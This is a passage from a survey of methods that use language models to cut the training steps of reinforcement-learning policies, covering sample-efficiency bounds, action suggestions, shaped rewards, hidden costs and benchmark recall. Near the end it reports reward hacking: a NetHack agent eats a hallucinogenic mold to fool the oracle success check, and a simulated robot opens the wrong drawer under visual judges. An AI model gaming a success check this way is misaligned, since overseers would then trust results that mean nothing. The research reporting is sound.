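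A language model can reduce the number of environment steps a policy needs for training by narrowing the set of actions the policy tries, or by shortening the delay between a useful action and its reward. Both methods also use resources that the step count doesn't include, such as model calls, discarded training runs and human work.

### Fewer actions to try

Suppose a household task requires five correct decisions in a row, each with 50 possible actions and only one right one. Random play gets all five right about once in 312 million attempts. If a language model narrows each choice to five actions and always keeps the right one, random play succeeds about once in 3,125 attempts.

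Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, derived a bound on how many episodes are enough when a language model suggests actions. Their algorithm, LINVIT, counts how often each action leads to each next state. From these counts it estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. It then looks for a policy that earns a high return but stays close to the language model's choices. In each state, the solution is

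$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Here π_LLM is the language model's distribution over actions. A larger λ makes the policy follow the language model more and the estimated returns less.

The bound depends on how far the language model is from the best policy π*, measured by the KL divergence and summed over the *H* steps of an episode:

$$D = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big]$$

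If the best policy always picks a single action, each term is simply −ln of the probability that the language model gives to that action. Apart from a constant and some logarithms, the number of episodes that suffices is

$$T \propto \frac{H^6 S A^4}{\varepsilon^2}\, D$$

where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. Halving the divergence halves the number of episodes.

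Suppose the best route through the room with two keys takes 40 moves, with five possible moves each time. If a language model gives every right move a probability of 0.8, its divergence is 40 × 0.223, or 8.9 nats. Choosing at random gives 64.4 nats, so the bound is about a seventh as high with the language model's guidance.

A single gap in the model's knowledge can undo much of this. If the model gives one of the 40 right moves a probability of one in a million, the divergence rises from 8.9 to 22.5. If the probability is exactly zero, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. LINVIT's final policy could never choose that move, because the policy formula multiplies by the model's probability. LINVIT would still try the move occasionally, since it reserves a small share of its exploration for the least certain action.

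Making one suggestion in ten random gives every move a probability of at least 0.02 and reduces the divergence in the example with the bad gap from 22.5 to 15.7.

The direction of the divergence also matters. LINVIT penalises the policy for taking actions that are unlikely under the language model, and the penalty has no upper limit. LLM4Teach reverses the two distributions, so it penalises the student for neglecting actions that are likely under the teacher. If the student finds a good action that has zero probability under the teacher, the penalty is finite, and it disappears once the distillation weight drops to zero.

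The bound relies on the strong assumptions that episodes have a fixed length and that states and actions are few enough to count, which rules out camera images. LINVIT also sets λ to ε/(2*D*), or uses an upper limit in place of *D*, but *D* depends on the best policy, which is unknown before training. The bound gives a sufficient number of episodes, which may not be the smallest number that would work.

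The printed proof also has errors. The theorem's formula for *T* leaves out *D*, which readers have to recover from the proof's last inequality, and the uncertainty term, as defined, never falls below 2*H*, however much data is collected. The result is therefore better as a guide to what makes a teacher useful than as an exact rate.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a simplified search in which a language model proposes actions at run time. With GPT-3, this search solved 97% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best earlier method they tested. They did not train a small policy, and the experiments do not test the bound.

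### Choosing among a model's suggestions

Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, trained networks to choose among a language model's suggestions. They call the model's distribution over actions a prior, because it expresses what seems sensible before the agent has any experience. Their method DQN-Prior adapts DQN, a standard algorithm that learns *Q* with a neural network. Each step works as follows:

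1. The language model Qwen-1.5, usually the version with 7 billion parameters, reads a description of the state and a list of legal actions. It generates five suggestions.
2. A network estimates *Q* for each suggestion. It consists of a frozen text encoder, BERT, followed by three trainable layers.
3. The agent picks one suggestion at random, with higher probabilities for higher estimates.
4. The result of the action updates the network. When the update estimates the future return, it considers only the suggestions for the next state.

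Yan and colleagues show that as the number of suggestions grows, this procedure approaches the same kind of policy as LINVIT's formula. With only five suggestions, the right action may not be among them. An action the language model produces 30% of the time has an 83% chance of appearing among the five, but one it produces 1% of the time has only a 5% chance.

The benefit was clearest in ALFWorld, where the agent has up to 50 legal actions and receives a reward only for finishing the task. DQN-Prior learned there, while ordinary DQN struggled to start learning. DQN-Prior also learned faster than DQN in a cooking game with at most eight actions and in Frozen Lake, a grid game with four actions. The language model could not solve Frozen Lake or the salad version of the cooking game by itself with one suggestion per state, so the network had learned something beyond the model's first choices.

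The abstract reports a reduction of more than 90% in the number of samples. This figure comes from offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded steps and never acts during training. The task is to chop a tomato and lettuce and serve them as a salad. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 for each chopped ingredient and 1 for the finished dish, minus a small penalty for each step. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a version of Q-learning that avoids overrating actions missing from the data, and CQL-Prior restricts it to the actions the language model suggests.

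| Recorded steps | CQL | CQL-Prior | Imitation of the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,186 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| 3,892 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 11,939 | 0.32 | Not tested | 0.53 |
| 23,869 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.74 |

CQL still failed to serve the salad when trained on 11,939 steps, while CQL-Prior usually succeeded with a tenth as many. However, the results show no saving for a score of about 1.3, because CQL-Prior reached that level only with the largest dataset. The datasets also differ in quality, with good examples making up about 48% of the smallest, 34% of the one with 11,939 steps and 30% of the largest. Comparing the methods at a given dataset size is fair, but the 90% saving in data applies to only one task and one target.

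Policies trained with DQN-Prior and CQL-Prior cannot run without the language model, because the network chooses among actions the model suggests. On 26 ALFWorld tasks not used in training, Qwen-1.5 succeeded 4% of the time with a single suggestion and 46% of the time when the CQL-Prior network chose among five.

A third method, GFlan-Prior, trains Flan-T5 small, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, using PPO and a KL penalty for departing from the larger model's suggestions. It clearly outperformed the same training without the penalty and did about as well as DQN-Prior.

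### Rewards that arrive sooner

A dense reward shortens the delay between an action and its reward, but it can also change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids changing the best policy by adding only the change in potential, γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Müller and Kudenko used this method with preferences from vision-language models.

A two-step task shows how the terms cancel. The agent picks up either the blue or the red key, then tries the blue door, and the episode ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 with the blue key, 0.9 with the red key (an error) and 0 at the end.

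| Choice | Shaped reward, step 1 | Shaped reward, step 2 | Return with shaping | Original return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Red key | 0.61 | −0.90 | −0.20 | 0 |

The mistake makes the red key look better at first, but the second step cancels that advantage. Shaping lowers both returns by 0.2, the potential of the starting state, so the blue key's return is still 0.9 higher.

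Most rewards from language models lack this guarantee because they add a score for the new state without subtracting the score of the old one. Motif divides its reward by the message count, which stops an agent from gaining reward by waiting, but the agent may still earn more by collecting new messages than by finishing the task.

The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learning algorithm with a shaped reward still estimates the distant effects of each action. If the potential equalled the best policy's value function, the shaped reward would be 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones, so an agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. An ordinary algorithm with γ = 0.99 would still consider rewards about 100 steps ahead.

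Their method, HuRL, therefore lowers the discount factor at the same time as it changes the reward. It uses a heuristic *h*(*s*), a guess at the best return available from a state, and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the earlier λs:

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\, h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

With λ = 1, the agent solves the original problem. With λ = 0, it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything later. A λ of 0.9 turns a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.891, which shortens the agent's effective horizon from 100 steps to about nine. Training starts with a lower λ and raises it towards 1, so the heuristic gradually loses its influence.

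The shorter horizon also keeps the agent from waiting. Suppose it stands at the blue door with the right key, *h* is 0.9 there and 0 after the episode ends, and λ is 0.5. Opening the door earns 1. Waiting earns about 0.45 per step, but with the lower discount factor, waiting forever adds up to only 0.88, so the agent opens the door. If *h* were 1.5, an overestimate, waiting forever would be worth 1.47, and the agent would wait unless λ were above about 0.98.

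This is why Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimistic heuristics, which never overestimate. They also prove that adding the same constant to *h* in every state changes nothing. This is useful for rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, whose zero point is arbitrary, as long as the constant also applies after the episode ends.

For a heuristic that is merely close to the true values, their guarantee is weak. If the largest error is *e*, apart from a constant, the loss from trusting the heuristic is at most

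$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2} e$$

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the factor in front of *e* is about 119. An error of 0.01 could cause a loss of up to 1.19, more than the reward for opening the door. The true loss may be far smaller, but the formula does not rule out a useless policy.

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, running each method 30 times. On a sparse-reward task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target, they used the arm's distance from the target as the heuristic. HuRL quickly reached the best performance, while SAC performed poorly with both the original reward and potential-based shaping. HuRL also learned faster on most of the four dense-reward tasks, although the gain was small on one and the final policy may have been worse on another.

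Applying the same heuristics through shaping made SAC learn more slowly than it did with the original reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of the rewards, which shaping changed. However, shaping helped in all seven of Müller and Kudenko's tasks.

These experiments did not use language models. A language model's preferences are a plausible source for the heuristic because they correlate with the value functions of good policies, and Klissarov and colleagues relate their own results to the heuristic-guided approach. But a heuristic can require extra data and tuning. For the dense-reward tasks, Cheng and colleagues fitted it to data from earlier SAC policies, and they tuned the λ schedule separately for each task and heuristic.

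### Costs outside the step count

A fair account of sample efficiency includes the steps used to train every policy, not just the final one. It also includes language model calls, any demonstrations, the training or programming of options, and the design of a captioner.

Eureka shows how much the last policy's learning curve can leave out. Each search has five rounds of 16 reward programs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task:

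$$5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$$

Eureka trains a separate policy for each reward program that runs. With up to 400 programs per task and another five runs to test the final reward, it needs up to 405 training runs per task, or 11,745 for all 29 tasks. Programs that crash reduce this number because they train nothing. At the 17% failure rate that Sun and colleagues measured for Eureka in their own tests, about 332 of the 400 programs would have trained a policy.

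Such a search is practical in Isaac Gym, which Ma and colleagues say can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster. In the real-arm tests of RoboReward, each policy practised for 6,000 steps, so 400 runs would take 2.4 million steps. If many policies later use the same reward, the steps used in the search are spread across them.

The table applies the account to methods of each type. A dash marks an entry without a figure.

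| Method | Environment steps | Model calls | Policies trained and discarded | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (direct scores) | 6,000 per task, on a real arm | At least 86 per task | None required | Demonstrations for the starting policy, and 45,072 graded examples for the judge. No options or captioner. |
| Motif (AI feedback) | At least a billion to collect messages, plus the agent's own training | About 500,000 | The policies that collected the messages | No demonstrations by people and no options. The game's messages replace a captioner. |
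| Eureka (reward code) | – | Up to 400 programs per task | Up to 400 per task | Source code and a fitness function. No demonstrations, options or captioner. |
| LLM4Teach (action supervision) | – | Several for each state the student visits, for 2,000 iterations | None required | Ready-made options and a hand-written captioner. No demonstrations. |
| DQN-Prior (action suggestions), tomato dish | About 2,900, at one call per step | 2,933, or 434 with a cache | None required | Text observations and a list of legal actions, both supplied by the game. No demonstrations or options. |

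The figures come from very different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They do show that each method moves work elsewhere. RoboReward needs few steps on the robot because its reward model was trained on videos already collected from other people's robots. ONI avoids Motif's separate data collection but keeps a language model running throughout training. LLM4Teach does not train and discard policies in MiniGrid, but its options already contain a path planner. The table also omits researchers' tuning runs.

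A method looks more efficient than it is when its baseline lacks the same help. PPO from scratch lacked the options that LLM4Teach's student had, and Motif's main baseline, RND, lacked the extra steps used to build Motif's dataset. Cheng and colleagues were stricter in their HuRL experiments. On the dense-reward tasks, every agent first imitated the same recorded data, so HuRL's advantage over SAC with the same start did not come from the data alone.

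In the Eureka experiments, Eureka tried 400 programs, while Language to Rewards tried 80, with 16 in each of five runs. Ma and colleagues gave Language to Rewards parts of the human reward functions, which Eureka did not have. Eureka was still ahead after a single round, when both had tried the same number of programs, which supports the claim that free-form programs are better than templates.

Yan and colleagues also measured time, calls and memory on the tomato dish, with one run per method. One of the methods they compared was TWOSOME, which trains the 7-billion-parameter model itself.

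| Method | Calls to the 7-billion-parameter model | Training time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-Prior, a call at every step | 2,933 | 31.1 minutes | 28.3 GB |
| DQN-Prior with a cache | 434 | 13.8 minutes | 28.3 GB |
| TWOSOME | 5,000 | 60.4 minutes | 25.0 GB |
| DQN without suggestions | 0 | 16.2 minutes | 17.9 GB |

The cache cut the number of calls by 85% and the time by more than half. It also improved performance, which Yan and colleagues attribute to avoiding the extra uncertainty that fresh suggestions introduce. However, as with cached scores, a mistake in the first answer lasts for the rest of training.

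Compared with ordinary DQN, the cached version of DQN-Prior saved only 2.4 minutes and used over 50% more memory, but it learned a better policy. Without a cache, the language model would have nearly doubled the training time. Steps in the game take very little time. On a robot, where steps are slower and may cause damage, the same reduction in steps would matter far more.

In 2026, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* both compared methods of searching for reward code under equal training budgets, and few of the more elaborate methods had a clear advantage. Total costs can still differ, because a method that also uses a vision-language model to examine each policy adds the cost of those calls.

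## Reliance on what the pretrained model already knows

The savings in environment steps come from knowledge the language model acquired before the small policy's training began. If the language model's training data covered the task poorly, its supervision may be useless or misleading, unless the prompt or extra training supplies the missing knowledge. Different kinds of supervision depend on different kinds of knowledge.

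| Kind of knowledge | Example from the room with two keys | Supervision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should open the blue door. | Every kind, unless the prompt states the goal |
| The rules | Only the blue key opens the blue door. | Judging partial progress, writing rewards for it, choosing between options |
| The effects of actions | A left turn and two steps forward bring the agent to the key. | Choosing individual moves |
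| The look of success | An open door looks different from a closed one. | Judging images |

### Inferring the goal of NetHack

In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 could work out what to aim for in NetHack. They removed the hint about what raises the score, leaving a prompt that named the game and told the model to recall its goal without giving any information about it. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still achieved good game scores, but restoring the one-sentence hint improved the scores significantly.

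Before choosing an annotator, Klissarov and colleagues tested two models' knowledge of NetHack. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly described a dungeon game whose hero must retrieve the Amulet of Yendor. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. They did not train agents on FLAN-T5's preferences, but a model that misidentifies the game this way would have little basis for favoring a staircase or a hidden passage.

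They also compared three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on the task of reaching the third dungeon level. The agents received both the environment reward and a reward based on the model's preferences, and their success rate rose with the size of the model. Larger models tend to know more about NetHack, but they also reason better and follow instructions more reliably, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these advantages contributed.

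The model's knowledge does not have to be perfect. Llama 2 once compared a blank message with "It's solid stone", the message for walking into a wall. It misinterpreted the second message as a description of the floor, but its label, that neither message showed progress, was still sensible.

### When the rules change

A familiar game with altered rules is a good test of whether a model applies the rules it is given or the ones it learned in pretraining. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues created such a game, Eldrow, by changing the colour code of Wordle. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word, and the colour of each letter shows whether it is in the right place (green), elsewhere in the word (yellow) or absent (black). If a new code swapped green and black, for example, a row of green letters would mark the worst possible guess, but a model relying on the usual rules would give that guess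 the highest reward.

The reward model trained on the language model's preferences matched a nearly optimal player's value function almost perfectly in ordinary Wordle, but very poorly in Eldrow. When Klissarov and colleagues added hints about Eldrow's new rules to the prompt, the match became as good as in ordinary Wordle. The language model could therefore use the new rules from the prompt, without further training.

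The experiment measured only agreement with a value function, not the success of a trained policy, and it covered only one altered game. The prompt for ordinary Wordle also explained the three colours, so the good result did not depend on memory alone. If the first Eldrow prompt still contained this explanation, the model was working from false rules, which is worse than having no rules.

Klissarov and colleagues used perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar the new rules were. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*_N, it is

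$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where *x*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for all the tokens before *xᵢ*. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. The description of Wordle's rules had a perplexity of 5.06 and the description of Eldrow's rules had 6.97. Because the difference was small, Klissarov and colleagues tried hints in the prompt before considering any training. This is a useful first check, but perplexity also depends on the wording of the text, and a model can find a rule easy to predict without applying it correctly.

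Similar tests have used Crafter, the game in which Du and colleagues tested ELLM. Many of its rules match common sense, such as needing a pickaxe to mine stone. *Mars* (2024), which changes the rules of Crafter, quizzed GPT-4 on the ordinary game, and the model answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions correctly. Another experiment gave the ordinary rules to a language model that played the altered game. In one type of altered world, this made the model play worse, possibly because the reminder of the usual rules made the unusual ones harder to work out. The language model chose actions itself, so the result is only indirect evidence about rewards. Together with Eldrow, it suggests that information in the prompt helps when it fits the environment and can do harm when it doesn't.

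Many gaps in a model's knowledge concern small facts. *From Laws to Motivation* (2024) gives the example of a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks in Minecraft but may take other materials in a similar game. A model that remembers the Minecraft recipe would have to find the new one by trial and error. Documentation may also omit such facts. *SmartPlay* (2023) notes that the text of Crafter's research paper leaves out some of the quantities a player needs, such as the amount of stone for a furnace.

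The language model's suggestions in ELLM fit the objects in the game but did not always account for the conditions for using them. They included mining stone without a pickaxe and making a crafting table without wood. Du and colleagues counted a suggestion as achieved if the agent tried the action in front of the right object, so agents sometimes earned a reward for trying to mine stone when they could not succeed. Of the actions that earned rewards, 66.5% were good and 32.4% were bad ones that did not deserve a reward, but the agents still learned useful skills.

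### Predicting what an action will do

In two-choice tests from 2024, Klissarov and colleagues found that a language model often failed to tell the next observation from a random one. They also ran a harder test in which the model had to generate the next observation.

| Domain | Accuracy of the predicted next observation |
|---|---|
| Web tasks | 65% ± 11.4 |
| Wordle | 28% ± 8.3 |
| NetHack | 0% ± 0.0 |

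They left out Meta-World because its observations are images, which the language models could not generate.

These figures reflect how hard each environment is to predict as well as what the model knows. The web tasks show the model everything relevant, and the same click always has the same effect. In NetHack, opening a door may reveal a room that nobody could have predicted, and fights depend on chance. Even an expert would often fail to predict the next screen, so the 0% does not mean that the model knew nothing about the game.

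A judge sees the result of each action and does not have to predict it, which helps explain why AI feedback still worked well in NetHack.

The 65%, 28% and 0% figures are for models from 2024, so they don't establish limits for current ones. Newer models play Crafter much better, which probably requires better predictions of what actions do, but game scores don't directly measure the accuracy of those predictions.

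### Teaching a model what success looks like

Policies trained on preferences from PaliGemma, the small vision-language model that judged the Meta-World tasks, succeeded only 15% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. PaliGemma's perplexity on captions of the scene was 16.03, which suggested that it did not understand the images well.

Klissarov and colleagues responded by fine-tuning PaliGemma on about 100 images of the task, training it further to predict the caption GPT-4o had written for each. After a few passes through these examples, policies trained on its preferences were much more successful. The captions did not rank the images, so the earlier failures seem to have come more from PaliGemma describing the scene poorly than from missing information about the goal.

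PaliGemma lost little of its general ability during the training. Klissarov and colleagues tested it on four standard benchmarks of visual understanding, and its scores fell only slightly overall. Its score on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, rose with more training.

They then trained PaliGemma to act in the same task by imitating an expert. To let the model output movements, they replaced its rarest tokens with codes for robot actions. Any significant improvement in the task now came with a nearly complete loss of the model's earlier knowledge, known as catastrophic forgetting.

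The repair moved knowledge from a larger model to a smaller one, so it would not have worked if GPT-4o had also misinterpreted the images. A person would then have had to write the captions, though writing 100 captions is little work compared with designing a reward by hand.

### Success on familiar benchmarks

Most of the environments in this field are public, and their documentation, source code and reward functions are often online. A language model may therefore do well because it has general knowledge of things like keys and doors, or because its training data included the benchmark. The difference doesn't matter much when training an agent to play NetHack, but only the general knowledge helps with a newly designed robot.

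In 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found clear evidence of recall when they tested PromptPO, in which Gemini 3 Pro writes policies as programs, on a maze from a public benchmark. The model had no internet access, but one of its programs contained the maze's layout, which appears in the published documentation. They used a new maze for the final comparison. A reinforcement learning agent would have had to discover the walls by running into them, so a comparison on the original maze would have greatly exaggerated the method's benefit.

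The evidence for reward code is weaker. Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned much about Eureka's two benchmarks, because they were released around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends. Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, which would be surprising if GPT-4 had copied them. But some of the tasks are new versions of older ones. Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to run forward, existed for years before Isaac Gym.

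*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examined the programs that Eureka wrote for Ant and found that two from the same round were the same function, although one called its main term "forward_velocity_reward" and the other "velocity_reward". The model may have recalled this function from pretraining, but rewarding speed and penalizing large actions is also an obvious answer to the task. It is more certain that 16 programs may contain far fewer than 16 distinct reward designs.

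The plain descriptions in LEARN-Opt do not hide which benchmark they describe either. The description of Ant, which Cardenoso and Caarls took partly from public documentation, begins by naming the researchers and the paper that introduced the environment. A model that has read about Ant would almost certainly recognize it. Even so, the average search produced a slower robot than the supplied reward did, so familiarity with a benchmark does not guarantee a good reward.

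Prior exposure to the tasks is harder to rule out with each new generation of models. *MLREF* (2026) tests a newer method for writing reward code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but keeps Eureka's environment setting. The argument about GPT-4's training data does not apply to this newer model, because papers, code and discussions about these tasks have been online for years. In the version of Eureka that *RDA* uses as a baseline, GPT-5 also receives the environment's code, including the success condition. The comparison between the two search methods is reasonable because both use the same model, but it provides little evidence of how either would perform on an unfamiliar machine.

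### Renamed variables and new environments

One way to test for recall is to rename every variable in a benchmark. The task and the physics stay the same, so a model that reasons from the code should do about as well as before, provided that the prompt still explains what each variable means. Without the explanations, a drop in performance could also come from losing the information in the names. In the room with two keys, a model can infer from the name "carried_colour" how to check for the blue key, but not from "x7". As GPT-4o's failures in Meta-World showed, reward code often depends on such functional knowledge.

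Direct tests of this kind seem to be rare in reward design. The closest evidence, from other work with code, is mixed. In *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged students' programs before and after the variable names were obscured. The change made no significant difference to either model. A classifier based on CodeBERT, a much older and smaller model, depended more on the names. Its F1 score on programs that passed all their tests fell from 0.65 to 0.53.

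Misleading names may be more of a problem than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 make deliberately unreadable code readable, and found that the model kept plausible but wrong names. The paper also cites an earlier study of CodeBERT-type models in which misleading names did more harm than random ones. If a simulator used "target_distance" for the distance to a red key that was not the target, a model relying on that name could write a program that rewards the agent for approaching the wrong key.

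*When Names Disappear* (2025) changes only the names in a program, for example by calling a function that adds numbers "compute_max", and then asks models to predict what the program does when it runs. This design would suit reward code well. A study could train a policy on each resulting program and compare the success rates.

*Text2Touch* (2025) uses model-written rewards in a new environment, where a robot hand turns objects by touch. Its simulator has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in the original Eureka examples. Eureka's standard prompt includes the environment's code but only a generic example of a reward function's inputs. Adding a complete list of variable names and types greatly reduced the number of failed programs and led to better policies. The models could write useful rewards for a fairly unusual task, but they needed precise information about its interface.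 Because this experiment improved the prompt and did not test recall, it does not show how much the models already knew about similar tasks.

The strongest recent test is NoiseWorld, a set of random grids with hidden effects. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill built it so that Gemini 3 Pro could not have seen the grids before. Each grid has 10 by 10 cells, and the agent has 100 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It loses 1 point per step and gains 1,000 at the goal. Some cells end the episode with a penalty of 1,000. The model received the layout as numbers, with no explanation of what each number meant.

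Gemini's best program was always in the first batch, which it wrote before receiving any results. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that Gemini relied on general knowledge of how to solve such problems. Its programs used standard planning methods, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. This kind of knowledge can transfer to a new environment even if facts about older environments do not.

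General knowledge of planning was not enough on the two grids where special cells had a required order, because it does not reveal an arbitrary rule. The test involved written policies, so it is uncertain whether a language model would be equally good at judging progress or writing rewards in the same grids.

### What newer models have changed

Models from 2025 and 2026 write better code and know more about common environments than those in the first experiments. They still need good information, as Claude Haiku 4.5's interface errors in MiniGrid and Gemini 3 Pro's failures in NoiseWorld showed.

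Switching between small models also made less difference than one might expect. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder. With almost all of them, the average search gave a worse reward than the one supplied with the simulator, while the best of several searches beat it on four of the five tasks. On the humanoid task, only a combination of two models beat the supplied reward. The six were mostly small, cheap models from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may be more consistent.

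It is harder to say how much of the progress since 2024 would carry over to unfamiliar tasks. A newer model may score higher on Crafter or Ant because it reasons better, because its training data included more about these environments, or both. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill recommend environments with randomly generated rules for this reason. The same approach would work for rewards. For instance, a test could change which key opens which door in every room and check whether the model's preferences follow the rule in the prompt.

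## Information that only the environment can supply

The correct reward or action can depend on a fact that is in neither the language model's input nor its training data, such as how an electrician wired one particular door. In that case, it doesn't help to use a model that has more information about doors and robots, or a prompt that explains an unusual rule.

### Two environments that look the same

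Suppose a room has two identical, unlabelled buttons, one that opens the door and one that ends the episode. The button that opens the door is on the left in building A and on the right in building B. The captioner produces the same sentence for both rooms, "Agent sees two buttons and a closed door."

Apart from random sampling, a language model's answer depends only on its input. Let *q* be the probability that the teacher recommends the left button after reading this caption. Because the caption is the same in both buildings, so is *q*. A student that copies the teacher perfectly succeeds with probability *q* in building A and 1 − *q* in building B. If both buildings are equally common, its average success rate is

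$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This holds for every value of *q*, so a more capable teacher cannot raise the average. General knowledge would help if the buildings were not equally common. If the teacher knew that the left button works in 80% of buildings, it could always recommend that button, and the student would succeed 80% of the time but still fail in every building of type B.

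Richer observations don't help a student trained by imitation either. The student's camera might show a wire running from the working button to the door, but the teacher's targets are the same whichever button works, so imitation doesn't train the student to use the wire.

A learner that receives reward from the environment can solve the problem. If it trains in building B, it gets a reward of +1 for pressing the right button and 0 for pressing the left one. Policy-gradient updates then raise the probability of pressing the right button until the policy almost always presses it.

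This works because the policy trains and runs in the same building. If the wiring changed in every episode and nothing in the room revealed it, no policy could choose the correct button more than half the time on average. If a wrong press wasted only a little time, a policy with memory could press the left button and try the right one if the door stayed shut. A language model could do the same if given a second caption, "Left button pressed, door still closed", because the two buildings would no longer produce the same input.

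### What each method can take in

The methods differ in how much of an action's outcome can reach the source of supervision.

| Source of supervision | What it can take in | In the room with two buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Action supervision | The state before the action, and earlier outcomes if the prompt includes them | The first recommendation is the same in both buildings |
| Direct scores and AI feedback | The result, as far as the caption or image shows it | The judge can reward the working button if the door is in view |
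| Reward code | Any variable the program can read | The reward is exact if a variable records whether the door is open |
| Environment reward | Whatever the task's own success check measures | The working button pays +1 |

Reward code can access more information in a simulator than on a real robot, where it can use only what the sensors measure or another program estimates. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a program that can compute the distance to an object from known positions but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness.

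Several things often stay hidden:

- **Friction.** A dry floor and a slightly oily one may look identical, but the same step is safe on one and makes a robot slip on the other.
- **Force.** An image of a gripper around a cup doesn't show how hard it squeezes.
- **Delay.** A single image contains no information about the time between a command and the movement.
- **Wear.** An old motor may turn less than a new one after the same command.
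- **Hidden state.** A closed drawer may be locked or empty.
- **A user's wishes.** "Tidy the desk" doesn't specify whether the open book should stay open.

A simulator has exact values for friction and force, but they may differ from those on a real floor. Environment reward also leaves out a user's wishes unless the user helps define the reward.

### How an agent hallucinated its goal

Training moves a policy towards whatever behaviour the reward favours. A gap in the reward may hardly matter early on, when the policy can do little, but become serious later. The oracle task in NetHack is an example.

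The oracle lives deep in the dungeon, but when Klissarov and colleagues examined agents trained on both the Motif reward and the environment reward, they found that the agents almost never left the first level. The successful agents followed this sequence:

1. The agent stays alive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
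3. The game now displays monsters as characters from other parts of the dungeon. The agent approaches a monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks.
4. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually appears as the oracle.
5. The environment's success check detects what looks like the oracle next to the agent and declares the task complete.

The button argument applies here to the reward instead of the advice. Because the real oracle and the hallucinated one look the same, a check based only on appearance must reward both.

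The fault was in the environment reward, not in Llama 2's preferences, but agents trained on the environment reward alone never found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the Motif reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could then use to exploit the flawed check. They use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases like this, where combining two rewards can lead to unwanted behaviour even though each leads to acceptable behaviour on its own. The trick also depended on the wording of Llama 2's prompt.

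In a repaired version of the task, success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained with both the Motif reward and the environment's reward could still solve it, though less often. Agents trained with the Motif reward alone did only slightly better than the baselines. Adding one variable to the success condition was enough to fix the task, but nobody would have known which variable to add without looking at what the agents did.

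People can make the same kind of mistake. *AI Finds A Way* recounts a 2017 project in which people compared video clips of a robot claw that was supposed to grasp an object. They saw only one camera angle, and the agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that the claw appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual depth cues.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

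*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with current visual judges. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one, which the paper calls a wrong-object failure. The researchers used PPO to train the robot's diffusion policy on different rewards. The policy had 252 million parameters, more than most small policies. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

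| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Each figure is uncertain by about 3 to 5 points, so the last change could be zero, but the other two increases in wrong-object failures are clear.

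Unlike in the oracle check, the judges had the information they needed, because the images showed which drawer was open. Robometer made little use of it. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one. The reward is equally uninformative for the policy whether a fact is missing from the judge's input or the judge doesn't use it.

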